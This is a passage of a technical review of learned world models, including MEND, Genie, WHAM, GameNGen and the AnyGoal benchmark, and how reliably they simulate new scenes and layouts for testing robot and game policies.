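A warning is more useful if it shows which part of the scene is wrong. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to do this for latent predictions. It distinguishes two sets of possible next states. R(z_t) contains every state that could follow from z_t after some action, and R(z_t, a_t) contains those that could follow from the action taken. A prediction outside R(z_t), such as an agent passing through a wall, is impossible. A prediction inside R(z_t) but outside R(z_t, a_t) is possible, but only after a different action.

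MEND adds noise to real next states and trains a separate network to estimate the way back to a valid state. For a predicted state ẑ_{t+1}, the network outputs a correction s(ẑ_{t+1} | z_t), and the warning is its squared length:

D = ‖s(ẑ_{t+1} | z_t)‖²

A long correction means the prediction is far from anything that could plausibly follow z_t. The network computes a separate correction for each of 196 image patches, so the longest ones show where the error probably is.

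Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on a different latent model, DINO-WM, in two simple navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. MEND's AUROC for detecting wrong predictions was 0.801 in Wall and 0.691 in PointMaze, compared with 0.648 and 0.631 for a simple statistical baseline. MEND located errors better in PointMaze, scoring 0.874 compared with 0.712 in Wall (random guessing would score 0.50). Moving predictions in the direction MEND suggested reduced their error by only 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze.

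Alrasheed and colleagues report lower detection scores than Hansen and Wang, but the two tests are not equally hard. Alrasheed and colleagues count a prediction as wrong if its error is above the median, which means that many predictions counted as wrong have nearly the same error as ones counted as right. The two studies also use different models and environments.

Two limitations of MEND matter more for testing policies. MEND compares each prediction with the current state z_t, so if the encoder has already put the wrong walls into z_t, a rollout that respects those walls will look valid. Its main signal also does not account for the action. The researchers added a check on whether the predicted change fitted the action, but it performed at chance (AUROC 0.490). If a policy runs past a coin and the model shows it collecting the coin, MEND could accept the result because another action would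 have made it possible.

### What more data repairs

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination come from gaps in data coverage, and they tried to close the gaps in two ways. They first rebalanced the existing data. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, so the researchers continued training with every task equally likely to be sampled. They measured image accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of 10 decibels means the squared error falls to a tenth. On familiar tasks, rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels, the model responded more to actions, and all three warning signals fell.

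Rebalancing barely changed reconstruction accuracy on images from the ten unseen tasks, which was 17.37 decibels before and 17.21 after, compared with about 38 on familiar tasks. Rollouts were still more than 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame.

The second remedy was to collect 50 new episodes per task and retrain on them. In one version, the model predicted the results of several action sequences, and the agent used the real simulator to run the sequence with the highest predicted round-trip error. The table gives the results on the unseen tasks. The planning score, from 0 to 1, measures how well an agent did when it used the model to choose actions. Random actions scored 0.118.

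| New data | Parts retrained | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout compared with repeating the last frame (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after rebalancing | None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | Transformer only | 17.21 | −11.29 | Not reported |
| No actions | Tokenizer and transformer | 34.74 | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | Tokenizer and transformer | 35.81 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
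| Guided by round-trip error | Tokenizer and transformer | 36.05 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert play | Tokenizer and transformer | 35.86 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | Tokenizer and transformer | 37.11 | +3.89 | 0.362 |

The second row is the best evidence that perception was the main obstacle. Retraining the transformer on the new tasks with the tokenizer frozen barely helped, but retraining both on the same data made a very poor rollout useful.

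The planning scores are harder to interpret because they come from only three episodes per task. They also don't measure the world model alone, since the planner starts from the suggestions of a policy trained to imitate the recordings. Even so, better images evidently do not guarantee better planning, because retraining on random or inactive episodes greatly improved the images but left the planning score lower than before.

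### Is hallucination a coverage problem?

The retraining results support Hansen and Wang's claim, as do their maps of four tasks, which show hallucinations concentrated in rarely visited states. But adding data from the target environment would probably help whatever the original cause of the hallucinations. Coverage must also mean more than the amount of data, because the number of training frames for a task hardly predicted failure.

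The study also does not rule out the model's design as a cause, since Hansen and Wang analysed a single architecture at one size. Hafner and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the training objective and the transformer, which reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video from 306 to 57. They tested general video quality in Minecraft, not new configurations, but the result shows that coverage is not the only thing that matters.

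In Hansen and Wang's comparison with other tokenizers, Wan 2.1, which was trained on a vastly larger video collection, reconstructed the unseen tasks at 36.62 decibels, slightly better than the familiar ones at 36.45. Its training data presumably did not include the ten unseen tasks, since Hansen and Wang created them for the study. A tokenizer can therefore encode a scene well without having trained on it. Broad training data is the likely reason, although the tokenizers also differ in design. The comparison covered only reconstruction, so it does not show that a model using Wan's codes would predict the new tasks correctly.

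If coverage means recordings of the exact configuration, the coverage claim predicts that the model will hallucinate in a configuration from which nobody can collect data. Neither of Hansen and Wang's remedies would help, because rebalancing needs existing recordings to reweight and targeted collection requires an agent to act in the configuration. A tester who can safely collect 50 episodes there can probably also run the policy there and observe what it does.

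If the training data only needs to cover the parts of a new scene, the prediction is more hopeful but much less definite. The model might succeed if it has learned to encode similar scenes and the relevant interactions appear elsewhere in its training data. The tester would still need to know which parts the data must cover, and the three warning signals do not show this.

In an intermediate case, a camera can record the configuration but the agent cannot safely act in it. Retraining on episodes without any actions raised reconstruction accuracy on the unseen tasks to 34.74 decibels, which was most of the possible improvement. Hafner and colleagues found something similar in Minecraft when they trained Dreamer 4 on video from all of the game's dimensions but supplied the players' actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary landscape. In the other two dimensions, which look very different,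 the model still achieved 76% to 80% of the accuracy improvement that came from having actions for all the video. When they left out video of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, the model generated Nether scenes poorly.

Suppose a robot must not leave broken glass on the floor. Its world model could be trained on footage of the glass filmed while the robot stands still, along with other recordings of the robot moving. This might be enough for the model to represent the glass and the approaching arm, but not what happens when the gripper touches a shard, unless the model had learned that from similar objects.

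## Supplying a new scene by image or text

A generative video world model can start without any footage of the scene, so a tester can set up a scene with broken glass without anyone breaking a glass. The tester can describe the scene in words or supply a picture, which can show a place that does not exist. The model may still simulate the scene incorrectly once the policy starts to act in it.

### How Genie makes video playable

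Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the first Genie model on 30,000 hours of internet videos from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games. The videos did not record which buttons the players pressed, so the model had to infer the actions from the pictures, using a tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model.

The video tokenizer compresses each frame into codes from a vocabulary of 1,024. It also uses earlier frames, so the codes can carry some information about motion.

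The latent action model compares each frame with the next one. Its encoder uses the frames so far, x₁ to x_t, and the next frame, x_{t+1}, to choose one of only eight action codes, ã_t. A decoder then has to predict the next frame without having seen it:

x̂_{t+1} = Decode(x₁, …, x_t, ã₁, …, ã_t)

The decoder receives only the past frames and the action codes, so training pushes the encoder to use its eight codes for the most important changes. In a platform game, those are mostly the character's movements. A code could also represent part of an outcome, such as a collision, although eight codes leave little room for that.

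The dynamics model is a transformer that predicts the next frame's codes from the past frames' codes and the actions. It fills in the next frame's codes over 25 steps.

A user starts a new world by supplying an image, which the tokenizer encodes. The user then picks one of the eight actions, the dynamics model predicts the next frame's codes, and the tokenizer's decoder turns those codes into a picture. Repeating this produces a playable video. Users have to learn what each action does by trying it, but Bruce and colleagues found that an action kept its meaning from one scene to another.

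The researchers also measured how much the actions affect the video. They generated video with actions inferred from a real clip and again with random actions, then compared the fourth frame of each with the real one. With a 2.5-billion-parameter version of the model, image accuracy was 1.91 decibels lower with random actions. The actions therefore affect the video on average, but they could still have little effect in some situations.

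Inferred actions are awkward for testing an existing policy, because someone has to match its button presses to the eight codes. Bruce and colleagues matched codes to button presses, the reverse direction, for CoinRun. They labelled expert videos with latent actions, trained a policy to imitate the labels, and used a small set of recordings with real actions to translate the labels into button presses. With as few as 200 expert samples for the translation, the policy scored as well as one trained on the experts' real actions. This is good evidence that the latent actions carry over to CoinRun, but little evidence about whether Genie can simulate a CoinRun level, because the policy was playing the real game.

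### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

The first Genie had a memory of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, and took about a second to generate each frame. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional worlds and replaced the eight inferred actions with keyboard and mouse controls. It generates frames by removing noise from latent codes, as Dreamer 4 does, and could redraw parts of a scene that had gone out of view. The announcement also included failures, such as a ghost that appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

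*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a version of Genie that runs in real time from a text prompt. Its visual memory reaches back as far as a minute. Users can also type changes to a running world, which Google DeepMind calls "promptable world events". Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional map of the scene, so any consistency comes from predicting each frame from the earlier ones. Google opened a prototype to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

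*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model with sound. For testing policies, the more important change is that Genie 4 works with Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. According to Hadsell and colleagues, one Gemini model grounds the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models interpret the prompts and plan events as the world changes.

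| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| **Starting scene** | Image | Image | Text | Text or image |
| **Controls** | Eight latent actions | Keyboard and mouse | Navigation and typed events | Keyboard, mouse and typed events |
| **Speed** | About 1 frame per second | Real time only at reduced quality | 24 frames per second | Real time |
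| **Duration** | 16 frames of memory | Up to a minute, usually 10–20 seconds | A few minutes | A few minutes |

Google DeepMind lists drift in details and objects among Genie 4's limitations. The drift becomes more noticeable in long sessions, after repeated edits, and when the user moves through the scene. Drift during movement is a problem for testing, since a policy usually has to move to carry out a task.

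The other listed limits would matter in some tests. Genie 4 cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, so a simulated kitchen may differ from the one where a robot will work. Legible writing often appears only if the prompt supplies it, which is a problem if the robot must obey a warning label. Complex interactions among several agents are still a research problem.

### Depicting, keeping and evolving a scene

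Suppose a tester asks for a platform level with a coin in the middle. The model first has to draw the coin in the right place. It then has to keep the coin there as the character moves, even if the coin leaves the screen for a while. Finally, it has to end the level when the character touches the coin, but not when the character runs past it. A model can draw the coin correctly and still fail at the other two tasks.

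The published demonstrations are strong evidence that world models can depict new scenes. Bruce and colleagues tested their platform-game model only on pictures unlike its training videos, including photographs and children's sketches, and the character visibly moved in each example they published. The Genie 4 examples include a landscape made entirely of stained glass and a river of pink satin through a meadow. Because these examples were selected, they show that such scenes are possible but not how often the model gets one wrong. Hadsell and colleagues note that the Genie 4 clips are recordings of real-time use, but shortened and chosen for illustration.

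There is less evidence that the models keep a scene consistent when parts of it leave view and return. In one Genie 3 video, the trees beside a Greek temple look the same after 20 and 40 seconds, although they have gone in and out of view. This is impressive for a model without a map, but a few good videos are not enough to estimate how often the models succeed.

Genie 2's videos show balloons bursting, doors opening and barrels exploding when shot. The results are plausible, and such events are common in games. But a world generated from an invented picture has no real counterpart, so nobody can tell whether a barrel exploded at the right moment or with the right force.

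Some tests depend very little on how well the model predicts the consequences of actions. Parker-Holder and colleagues placed SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in games, in front of two generated houses, one on the left with a red door and one on the right with a blue door. They told it to open one door, then the other. An agent that had learned to go left whatever the instruction would walk to the wrong door when told to open the blue one. The test can catch this fault as long as Genie 2 keeps both doors in place for a few seconds and responds correctly to walking, regardless of what it generates behind the doors.

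A test of whether a robot cleans up broken glass would demand much more, and it would also need controls that the model may not have. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list a limited range of actions among Genie 3's weaknesses, and note that the agent does not necessarily perform the events a user types. A tester can type that a glass falls, but that does not test whether the robot would have knocked it over.

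### How often an inserted object survives

In *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) measured how well a model keeps an edited scene. They trained the model, WHAM, on about 500,000 recorded player sessions of *Bleeding Edge*, a combat game for two teams of four. The data totaled more than seven years of play. WHAM turns each frame into 540 codes and predicts both frames and controller actions from the previous second.

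The researchers took frames that WHAM had not trained on and edited in a power cell (an object in the game), another player's character, or a jump pad (part of the map). They put each addition in a plausible position that was new for it. WHAM then generated ten one-second videos for each edited scene, starting from either one edited frame or five in a row. People watched the videos and judged whether the added object persisted.

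| Inserted object | After one edited frame | After five edited frames |
|---|---|---|
| Power cell | 58% | 86% |
| Character | 45% | 85% |
| Jump pad | 58% | 98% |

A single edited image was not enough. Conflicts with earlier, unedited frames cannot explain the failures, because the model received no other frames. Five edited frames worked much better, perhaps because they made it clearer that the object was a lasting part of the scene. A short edited clip may therefore be a better starting input for a policy test than a single image.

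Even the higher figures were measured under easy conditions. The player stood still throughout, and the researchers avoided scenes with much camera movement, special effects or interaction between characters, so as to isolate persistence from everything else a world model has to do. But a policy under test would move, and would run for longer than a second. If an object had an 86% chance of surviving each second, it would have only a 22% chance of surviving ten. The true figure could be much higher, because the model may lose objects mainly at the start and keep the rest indefinitely, but one-second videos can't show whether it does.

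The samples are also fairly small. The power cell and character figures are each based on 80 videos from eight edited scenes. The paper's main text also gives eight locations for the jump pad, but its methods section gives four, which would make 40 videos.

Characters roam all over the map, so a scene with one inserted in an empty spot may be little more than an unseen sample from the training distribution. Jump pads have fixed locations, but in one example Kanervisto and colleagues placed one in an area where neither the game nor the training data ever had one, and the pad persisted for the whole clip. This is a true recombination, closer to moving the coin in CoinRun than anything in the Genie demonstrations.

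In one of the study's clips, an inserted opponent begins attacking the player and causes damage, so the model evidently did more than preserve the inserted pixels. But the persistence scores don't count such reactions, so a jump pad that stayed visible but failed to launch anyone would still have passed.

### Why a stable game can still lose an edit

WHAM can also generate two minutes of consistent ordinary gameplay, although its input covers only the previous second. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* for GameNGen, which simulates the shooting game *Doom*. GameNGen receives its last 64 frames, a little over three seconds, yet much of the game's state persists for far longer. Training the model with more than a few frames of history brought only small improvements.

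The likely explanation is that these models store the familiar maps in their weights. When a player turns back towards a known corridor, the model can redraw it from training even if the corridor has dropped out of memory. An edit gets no such help. Once a moved coin has been out of view for longer than the model's memory, the weights can only suggest where coins usually are. Stability in the ordinary game is therefore weak evidence that an altered version will be stable too. (This is an inference, since neither study compares the two over long periods.)

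A standard remedy for drift might even make this worse. When GameNGen generates frames from its own output, small errors build up, and without a remedy the picture degrades badly after 20 to 30 frames, even if the player stands still. Valevski and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past frames during training and giving the network the noise level as an input. The network learned to correct flaws in its earlier frames, and the simulation then stayed stable for minutes. But such a network might also alter or remove an unfamiliar object. It would be worth testing this directly by comparing how long edits last with and without the added noise.

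### Realistic video can still be wrong

Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that Genie has no game engine running in the background, and says that "when the model is doing a good job, it looks realistic." A game engine would keep an exact record of where a coin is and apply a rule when the character touches it. A Genie model has only its predictions, which can be wrong even when the picture looks realistic.

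*Doom* shows the difference clearly, because the real game is available for comparison. Ten people watched short clips of GameNGen and *Doom* side by side and tried to pick the real game. They were right only 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of simulated play, they were at chance. (The researchers themselves, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell after a few seconds.)

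When GameNGen received the same actions as a recorded game, its video often departed from the recording after a few steps. Valevski and colleagues attribute this mostly to small differences in movement speed that add up. The simulation still looked like *Doom*, and the error hardly matters to a player, but it could matter a lot in a policy test where success depends on whether a jump just reaches a platform.

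The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* presents typed events as a way to "model counterfactuals". In Oh's hierarchy of reasoning, counterfactual questions include whether one thing caused another and what would have happened otherwise. Answering such a question about the coin requires two rollouts that differ only in the coin's position. If typing "move the coin to the middle" also narrows a gap or slows an enemy, a tester cannot attribute a change in the policy's behaviour to the coin's position. A demonstration that Genie 3 can add a requested object does not establish that everything else stays the same.

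### Why absence is hard to verify

Anyone with the CoinRun training levels can check that the coin is always at the right end. Kanervisto and colleagues could make the same kind of check for the jump pad, because WHAM was trained on recordings of a single game. Outsiders cannot check the training data for the Genie models. Bruce and colleagues chose not to release their training videos or any examples from them. Their claim that the model was "almost certainly" never trained on CoinRun is reasonable, but they built their dataset from a keyword search for platform games, and CoinRun is one. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe Genie 2's training data only as a large-scale video dataset. Genie 4 builds on Gemini models, which makes it even harder to determine what data the whole system was trained on.

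Releasing the training videos would only partly help to establish whether a scene is new. A search could establish that no video shows a river of pink satin in a meadow, but the videos probably do show satin, rivers and meadows, and perhaps flags or scarves rippling in the wind. Most of the striking demonstrations are probably recombinations of this kind. To show that a scene is more than a recombination, one would have to search for everything that resembles it in a relevant way, and there is no agreement on which resemblances are relevant.

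Testers need to know what was in the training data to decide how far to trust a simulation. They cannot check the simulation in the dangerous configuration itself, so they have to rely on how well the model did in safer ones. If the safer scenes are common in internet video and the dangerous one is rare, the model may be much less accurate on the dangerous scene than on the safer ones. Without knowing the training data, testers cannot tell how different the two cases are. A tester who only wants a correct simulation might not care whether the scene is new to the model, and would benefit if Genie had already seen many videos of, for example, broken glass.

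Researchers can run cleaner experiments on models whose training data is known, such as WHAM, and can also invent tasks for the purpose, as Hansen and Wang did. However, results from a model of one combat game may not apply to a model trained on a large share of the internet's video.

### When a planner supplies the outcome

Pairing Genie 4 with Gemini increases a risk that was smaller in earlier versions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that Genie 3 receives no information about the agent's goal and simulates the future from the agent's actions. In a robotics demonstration of Genie 4, by contrast, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions as it generates the video.

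A caption that describes the task can make a faulty policy appear to succeed. Suppose the caption reads "the robot puts the brush in the bowl", but the policy under test reaches for a banana. If the caption influences the video more than the policy's arm movements do, the video may show the arm moving towards the brush, or the brush appearing in the bowl anyway. Dreamer 4 guards against this by keeping task information out of the part of the model that predicts frames.

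Genie 4's design suggests that it would do this, but Hadsell and colleagues report no experiment testing it. One of their examples shows how easily a prompt can include the outcome. Under a heading about plausible cause and effect, the prompt describes a robot arm dispensing liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Because the prompt mentions the sparks, their appearance in the video does not show that the model predicted what the liquid would do.

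A planner could also make a simulation more accurate. Gemini can presumably predict that a dropped glass will break, and a written record of the scene might stop a coin from disappearing when it leaves the screen. But goal misgeneralization is unexpected behaviour, so a planner that keeps events coherent by steering them towards the expected ending would hide the behaviour the test is meant to find.

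Testers could check for this with little effort by replaying one fixed sequence of arm movements with a caption describing success, with one describing failure, and with no caption. The outcome should be the same each time. They could also keep the success caption and command the arm to stay still. If the brush ends up in the bowl anyway, the caption caused that outcome.

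## New layouts and placements under unchanged rules

Moving a coin or a wall doesn't change the physics of an environment, so a world model that has learned the physics should still make accurate predictions. Games and simulators are good for testing this because the program can compute the correct outcome, which nobody can do for an invented Genie scene. Some models fail at tasks that look trivial, while others handle rooms they have never encountered. The results depend heavily on how the model receives the scene, what its training data covered, whether objects touch, and how the researchers measured success.

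### Eight variants of four tasks

Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal, a benchmark from October 2026, to test recombination but no harder form of generalization. They trained models on expert recordings of four tasks and tested them on eight variants. The variants keep the same physics and ranges of positions and actions. Only the goal changes, which puts the agent and the objects into combinations the experts rarely produced.

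| Training task | Variant without deliberate contact | Variants that require contact |
|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom:** go through a narrow gap to a target | **TR-Route:** follow a triangular route | None |
| **Push-T:** push a T-shaped block into a fixed position | **Avoid-T:** go to a corner without touching the block | **Stack-T:** lay the block across the target, turned the opposite way; **Anti-goal:** push the block away from the target |
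| **Insert-Peg:** carry a peg to a slot and insert it | **Avoid-Peg:** move the arm around the box without touching the peg | **Extract-Peg:** pull the peg out and put it somewhere else |
| **Cube:** pick up a cube and move it | **Cube-Hop:** move and turn the gripper, leaving the cube alone | **Cube-Diagonal:** grip the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces |

Five of the models work from images. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model each learn their own compressed code, and the Sensorimotor model must also infer the action taken between two successive codes. DINO-WM predicts the features of a large pretrained image network. DriftWorld generates pixels directly, and IRASim generates codes that a pretrained decoder turns into video. Three further predictors receive the true state as a list of numbers, such as positions and angles, so their errors cannot come from processing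 images. Two of these are transformers, and the other is a reduced version of DriftWorld.

The researchers measured prediction error 5 and 25 environment steps ahead and compared it with the same model's error on its training task. They also tested each model in planning. The planner used the model to predict where 300 action sequences would lead, kept the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, drew new sequences similar to those, and repeated this 30 times. The agent then carried out the resulting 25-step plan and could plan once more if it had not reached the goal.

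### Why contact is harder

The table gives the range across the three predictors that received the true state. The last column is the error five steps ahead, as a multiple of the error on the training task.

| Variant | Planning success on training task | Planning success on variant | Relative prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TR-Route** | 99–100% | 100% | 0.01–1.0 |
| **Avoid-T** | 89–93% | 99–100% | 1.2–1.3 |
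| **Avoid-Peg** | 71–74% | 81–92% | 0.1–1.5 |
| **Cube-Hop** | 21–30% | 58–95% | 0.06–30 |
| **Stack-T** | 89–93% | 54–71% | 70–476 |
| **Anti-goal** | 89–93% | 76–81% | 13–52 |
| **Extract-Peg** | 71–74% | 17–25% | 4–54 |
| **Cube-Diagonal** | 21–30% | 11–19% | 0.6–1,026 |

Planning worked about as well or better in the four variants without deliberate contact, and worse in the four that required it. In the contact variants, prediction error was often one to three orders of magnitude higher than on the training task.

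Movement in open space works much the same everywhere, but the effect of a push depends on how the objects are arranged. An unfamiliar arrangement can therefore produce an effect that is absent from the model's training data.

Cube-Hop does not fit this explanation well. The gripper moves freely, yet the two transformers' errors were 14 and 30 times higher than on the training task, and 32 and 181 times higher when predicting 25 steps ahead. Planning still improved. Planning requires only one action sequence that reaches the goal, and in open space many sequences do. The task may also be easier. To succeed, the gripper must reach the right position and angle, and the cube must be within 4 centimetres of its goal, which in Cube-Hop it already is if the gripper leaves it alone.

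A very large ratio can come from a very small error on the training task as well as from a large error on the new one. On Cube-Diagonal, one transformer's error was 940 times its error on the training task, while the reduced DriftWorld's was only 0.58 times its own. But on the training task, the reduced DriftWorld's error was already about 930 times the transformer's. If both errors are measured on the same scale, the transformer's error on Cube-Diagonal was roughly equal to the reduced DriftWorld's error on the training task.

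Cube-Diagonal is also arguably more than a recombination. The gripper's angle and the cube's angle each stay within their usual range, but Nam and colleagues describe the diagonal grip as a new kind of contact. If the list of factors included the angle between gripper and cube, its new value might count as extrapolation. The coin's distance from the end wall in CoinRun raises the same problem.

### When the model has only images

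Working from images changed which variants were hard. The table gives planning success for Push-T and its variants.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LeWorldModel** | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% | 56.7% |
| **Sensorimotor World Model** | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| **DINO-WM** | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| **DriftWorld** | 43.3% | 0% | 19.3% | 14.0% |
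| **IRASim** | 5.3% | 0% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| **True-state predictors** | 89–93% | 99–100% | 54–71% | 76–81% |

Avoid-T, which only requires moving to a corner without touching the block, was the easiest variant for the predictors given the true state and the hardest for most of the image models. The motion was clearly learnable from the recordings, so the image models probably struggled because of how they encode unfamiliar-looking frames. A tokenizer can make a similar error when it draws the walls of a training maze in place of new ones.

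DriftWorld's prediction error on Avoid-T was 0.71 times its error on Push-T, even though planning success dropped from 43.3% to zero. A likely reason is that the error averages over the whole image. In Avoid-T the block stays still, which makes most of the image easy to predict, and the agent covers only a small part of it.

The Sensorimotor World Model did much better on Avoid-T than LeWorldModel, although the two share an architecture and differ mainly in how training keeps their codes informative. The Sensorimotor model has to recover the action from successive codes, which seems to preserve the information needed for movement. Across all four tasks, it planned at least as well on the variant without deliberate contact as on the original task. When the variant involved deliberate contact, however, its success fell from 70% on Insert-Peg to 24% on Extract-Peg.

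Unfamiliar-looking frames don't fully explain the drop in planning success either. In TwoRoom only the agent's position varies, so every frame of TR-Route resembles frames from training. Planning success still fell from 89% to 81% for LeWorldModel, from 90% to 73% for DriftWorld and from 76% to 62% for IRASim, while their prediction errors stayed about the same or fell. A model can predict the next code accurately even if the distance between codes is a poor measure of how far the agent is from its goal.

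### Predicting the expert's habit

To find out whether a model was predicting the expert's usual move instead of the effect of the supplied action, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action a with other actions a′, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal prediction changed:

S(s) = (1/|A′|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

The sum runs over a fixed set A′ of nine replacement actions, all within the range of the training data, and φ is the model's internal representation. A low score means the model predicts nearly the same thing whatever the agent does. Insert-Peg's actions are motor commands with no obvious direction, so the researchers ran candidate commands in the simulator and chose nine that moved the hand to positions spread evenly over a small grid.

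In all four environments, the score was lower where the experts' behaviour was most predictable, such as when the agent was far from the block in Push-T. In Cube, it was lower when the gripper was close to the table and mostly moving up or down.

This is suggestive, but a low score is not necessarily a mistake, because several actions have the same result when an agent is up against a wall. A stricter test would compare the score with how much the true outcomes differ. One-sided recordings also can't fully explain the failures on Avoid-T, because the predictors given the true state learned from the same experts and planned almost perfectly.

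The measure could still help test a policy, since it requires no correct answer for comparison. Before trusting a rollout in which a character collects a coin, a tester could supply different actions near the coin and see whether the prediction changes.

### Moving the walls

AnyGoal leaves the walls where they were. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two small model-based agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a grid world and tested their models in three other rooms with no further training. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and a step succeeds if the next cell is free. These rules are the same in every room. The researchers trained six copies of each agent for 100,000 steps with each of three kinds of input:

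- the agent's coordinates and direction
- its direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, behind, left and right
- both together

They report the error in a new setting, E, relative to the average error in the training room:

G = log₁₀(E / E_train)

A value of 1 means ten times the training error. Models given coordinates made larger errors in the other rooms, especially further from the training range. Models given distances were much more stable, and models given both fell in between.

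The other rooms differ in both location and layout, so Mesbah and Wu also changed one at a time. In the cleanest test, they kept the room the same and shifted its coordinates by 26 or 39 cells. The models that used coordinates got worse as the shift grew. The shift required them to extrapolate, but it did not change the inputs to a model that receives only distances and direction.

When the layout changes but the location stays the same, a model that receives only coordinates has no information about where the new obstacles are, so some of its errors are unavoidable however well it has learned the rules. Mesbah and Wu designed the distance input to ignore location, which they acknowledge makes it a favorable case. Real camera images probably mix useful information about nearby objects with incidental information about location.

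TD-MPC learns its own internal code, which did not reliably discard the irrelevant coordinates, though in principle it could have. The researchers trained a simple classifier in the original room to read the agent's direction from the code, and it did not always work in the other rooms. The largest failures came when the input was absolute position and the room had shifted.

### More varied behaviour does not supply new layouts

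If expert recordings are too narrow, an obvious remedy is to add random actions. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, varied the amount of randomness in three games for several agents. In one, they open a red door and then a blue one. In another, they find their way to goals without colliding. In the last, two agents have to pass each other in a corridor with a single recess. The recordings follow a mixture of expert and random behaviour:

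P(a | s) = (1 − σ) π_E(a | s) + σ ζ(a)

Here π_E is the expert policy, ζ is a random policy, and σ sets the share of random actions, from 0 for pure expert play to nearly 1 for almost pure exploration.

When the layout stayed the same and only the agents' behaviour changed, increasing the randomness σ reduced the models' errors on an adversarial policy, by up to a factor of about 100 in the navigation game. This is encouraging for policy testing, because a faulty policy may behave quite unlike an expert.

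The opposite happened on Ghosh's three altered layouts, where the median error relative to the training layout rose from 1.9 times at σ = 0.01 to 5.3 times at σ = 0.99. This ratio rose in 93% of 96 paired comparisons. Ghosh's explanation is that random actions take the agents to more places and situations, but only within the old geometry.

That seems right, but the ratios don't show that random data made the models worse in the new layouts. Each ratio is the model's error in the new layout divided by its error in the training layout, so it would rise if randomness reduced only the training error. The safer conclusion is that the benefit did not fully carry over to the new layouts.

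Ghosh also tested a variant called Wrap, which changes only the transition rule and keeps the geometry. The relative error stayed at about 1.0 for every value of σ. Ghosh takes this to mean that unfamiliar coordinates cause the large errors, and that the learned dynamics are not fragile. The result is good evidence about the coordinates, but the models can't have known the new rule, because Ghosh did not retrain them. They would have predicted the old outcome wherever the new rule produced a different one. Those cases must have contributed little to the average error, though they may be the ones a policy test is meant to examine.

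Some new layouts are easier than the original. In a version of the door game with the red door shut, the best model's error was 0.16 times its error on the training layout, because the agent was confined to a smaller area.

The model's design also made some difference. Ghosh restricted some models so that each prediction depended mainly on the variables that seemed to cause it. On a stretched version of the door game in which agents saw only part of the scene, a restricted model had about half the error of an unrestricted one. Deliberately corrupting the restrictions raised errors in every group of environments, by median factors of 1.16 to 17.9, so built-in structure helps only if it is correct.

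### Where new layouts worked

The most encouraging results come from text environments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict what happens in ALFWorld, a household game in which an agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and reads the result. They trained the models on 40,000 episodes played by GPT-4o. The better of their two models predicted the next state word for word 99.87% of the time.

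Li and colleagues then tested rooms of a familiar type with a new layout, and rooms of new types or with unseen layouts. In both cases, agents succeeded about as often inside the world model as in the game. They conclude that the models learned transferable rules instead of memorizing rooms.

This conclusion is fair, but the models had a major advantage. At the start of each episode, they received a complete list of the room's contents, including what was inside every closed cabinet. To predict what opening a cabinet would reveal, a model mostly had to find the right line in the list. A new layout only changes the list, and the model doesn't have to interpret images or calculate forces or angles. In these respects, the task is closer to the free-movement variants with the true state than to any task for a camera-based model. A text model may be a good choice if a tester can write down the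 whole scene and the rules are simple.

World models have also helped robots cope with moved objects. Robot policies that imitate demonstrations can learn to reach for a particular place instead of a particular object, the same fault seen in CoinRun. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this. A vision-language model locates the target using several camera views of the real scene and proposes a movement. A video world model predicts the result, and the vision-language model corrects obvious problems, such as a gripper about to hit the rim of a basket. The system then uses the world model to test a grid of nearby positions and picks the one with the best predicted result. The paper reports that the system found objects in their new positions, while imitation policies tended to reach for the old ones.

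The video model's input probably helps. The model receives drawings of the robot's skeleton in each future position, from the camera's viewpoint, rather than a list of motor commands. Because it doesn't have to learn how commands move the arm, its training can focus on how the surroundings respond.

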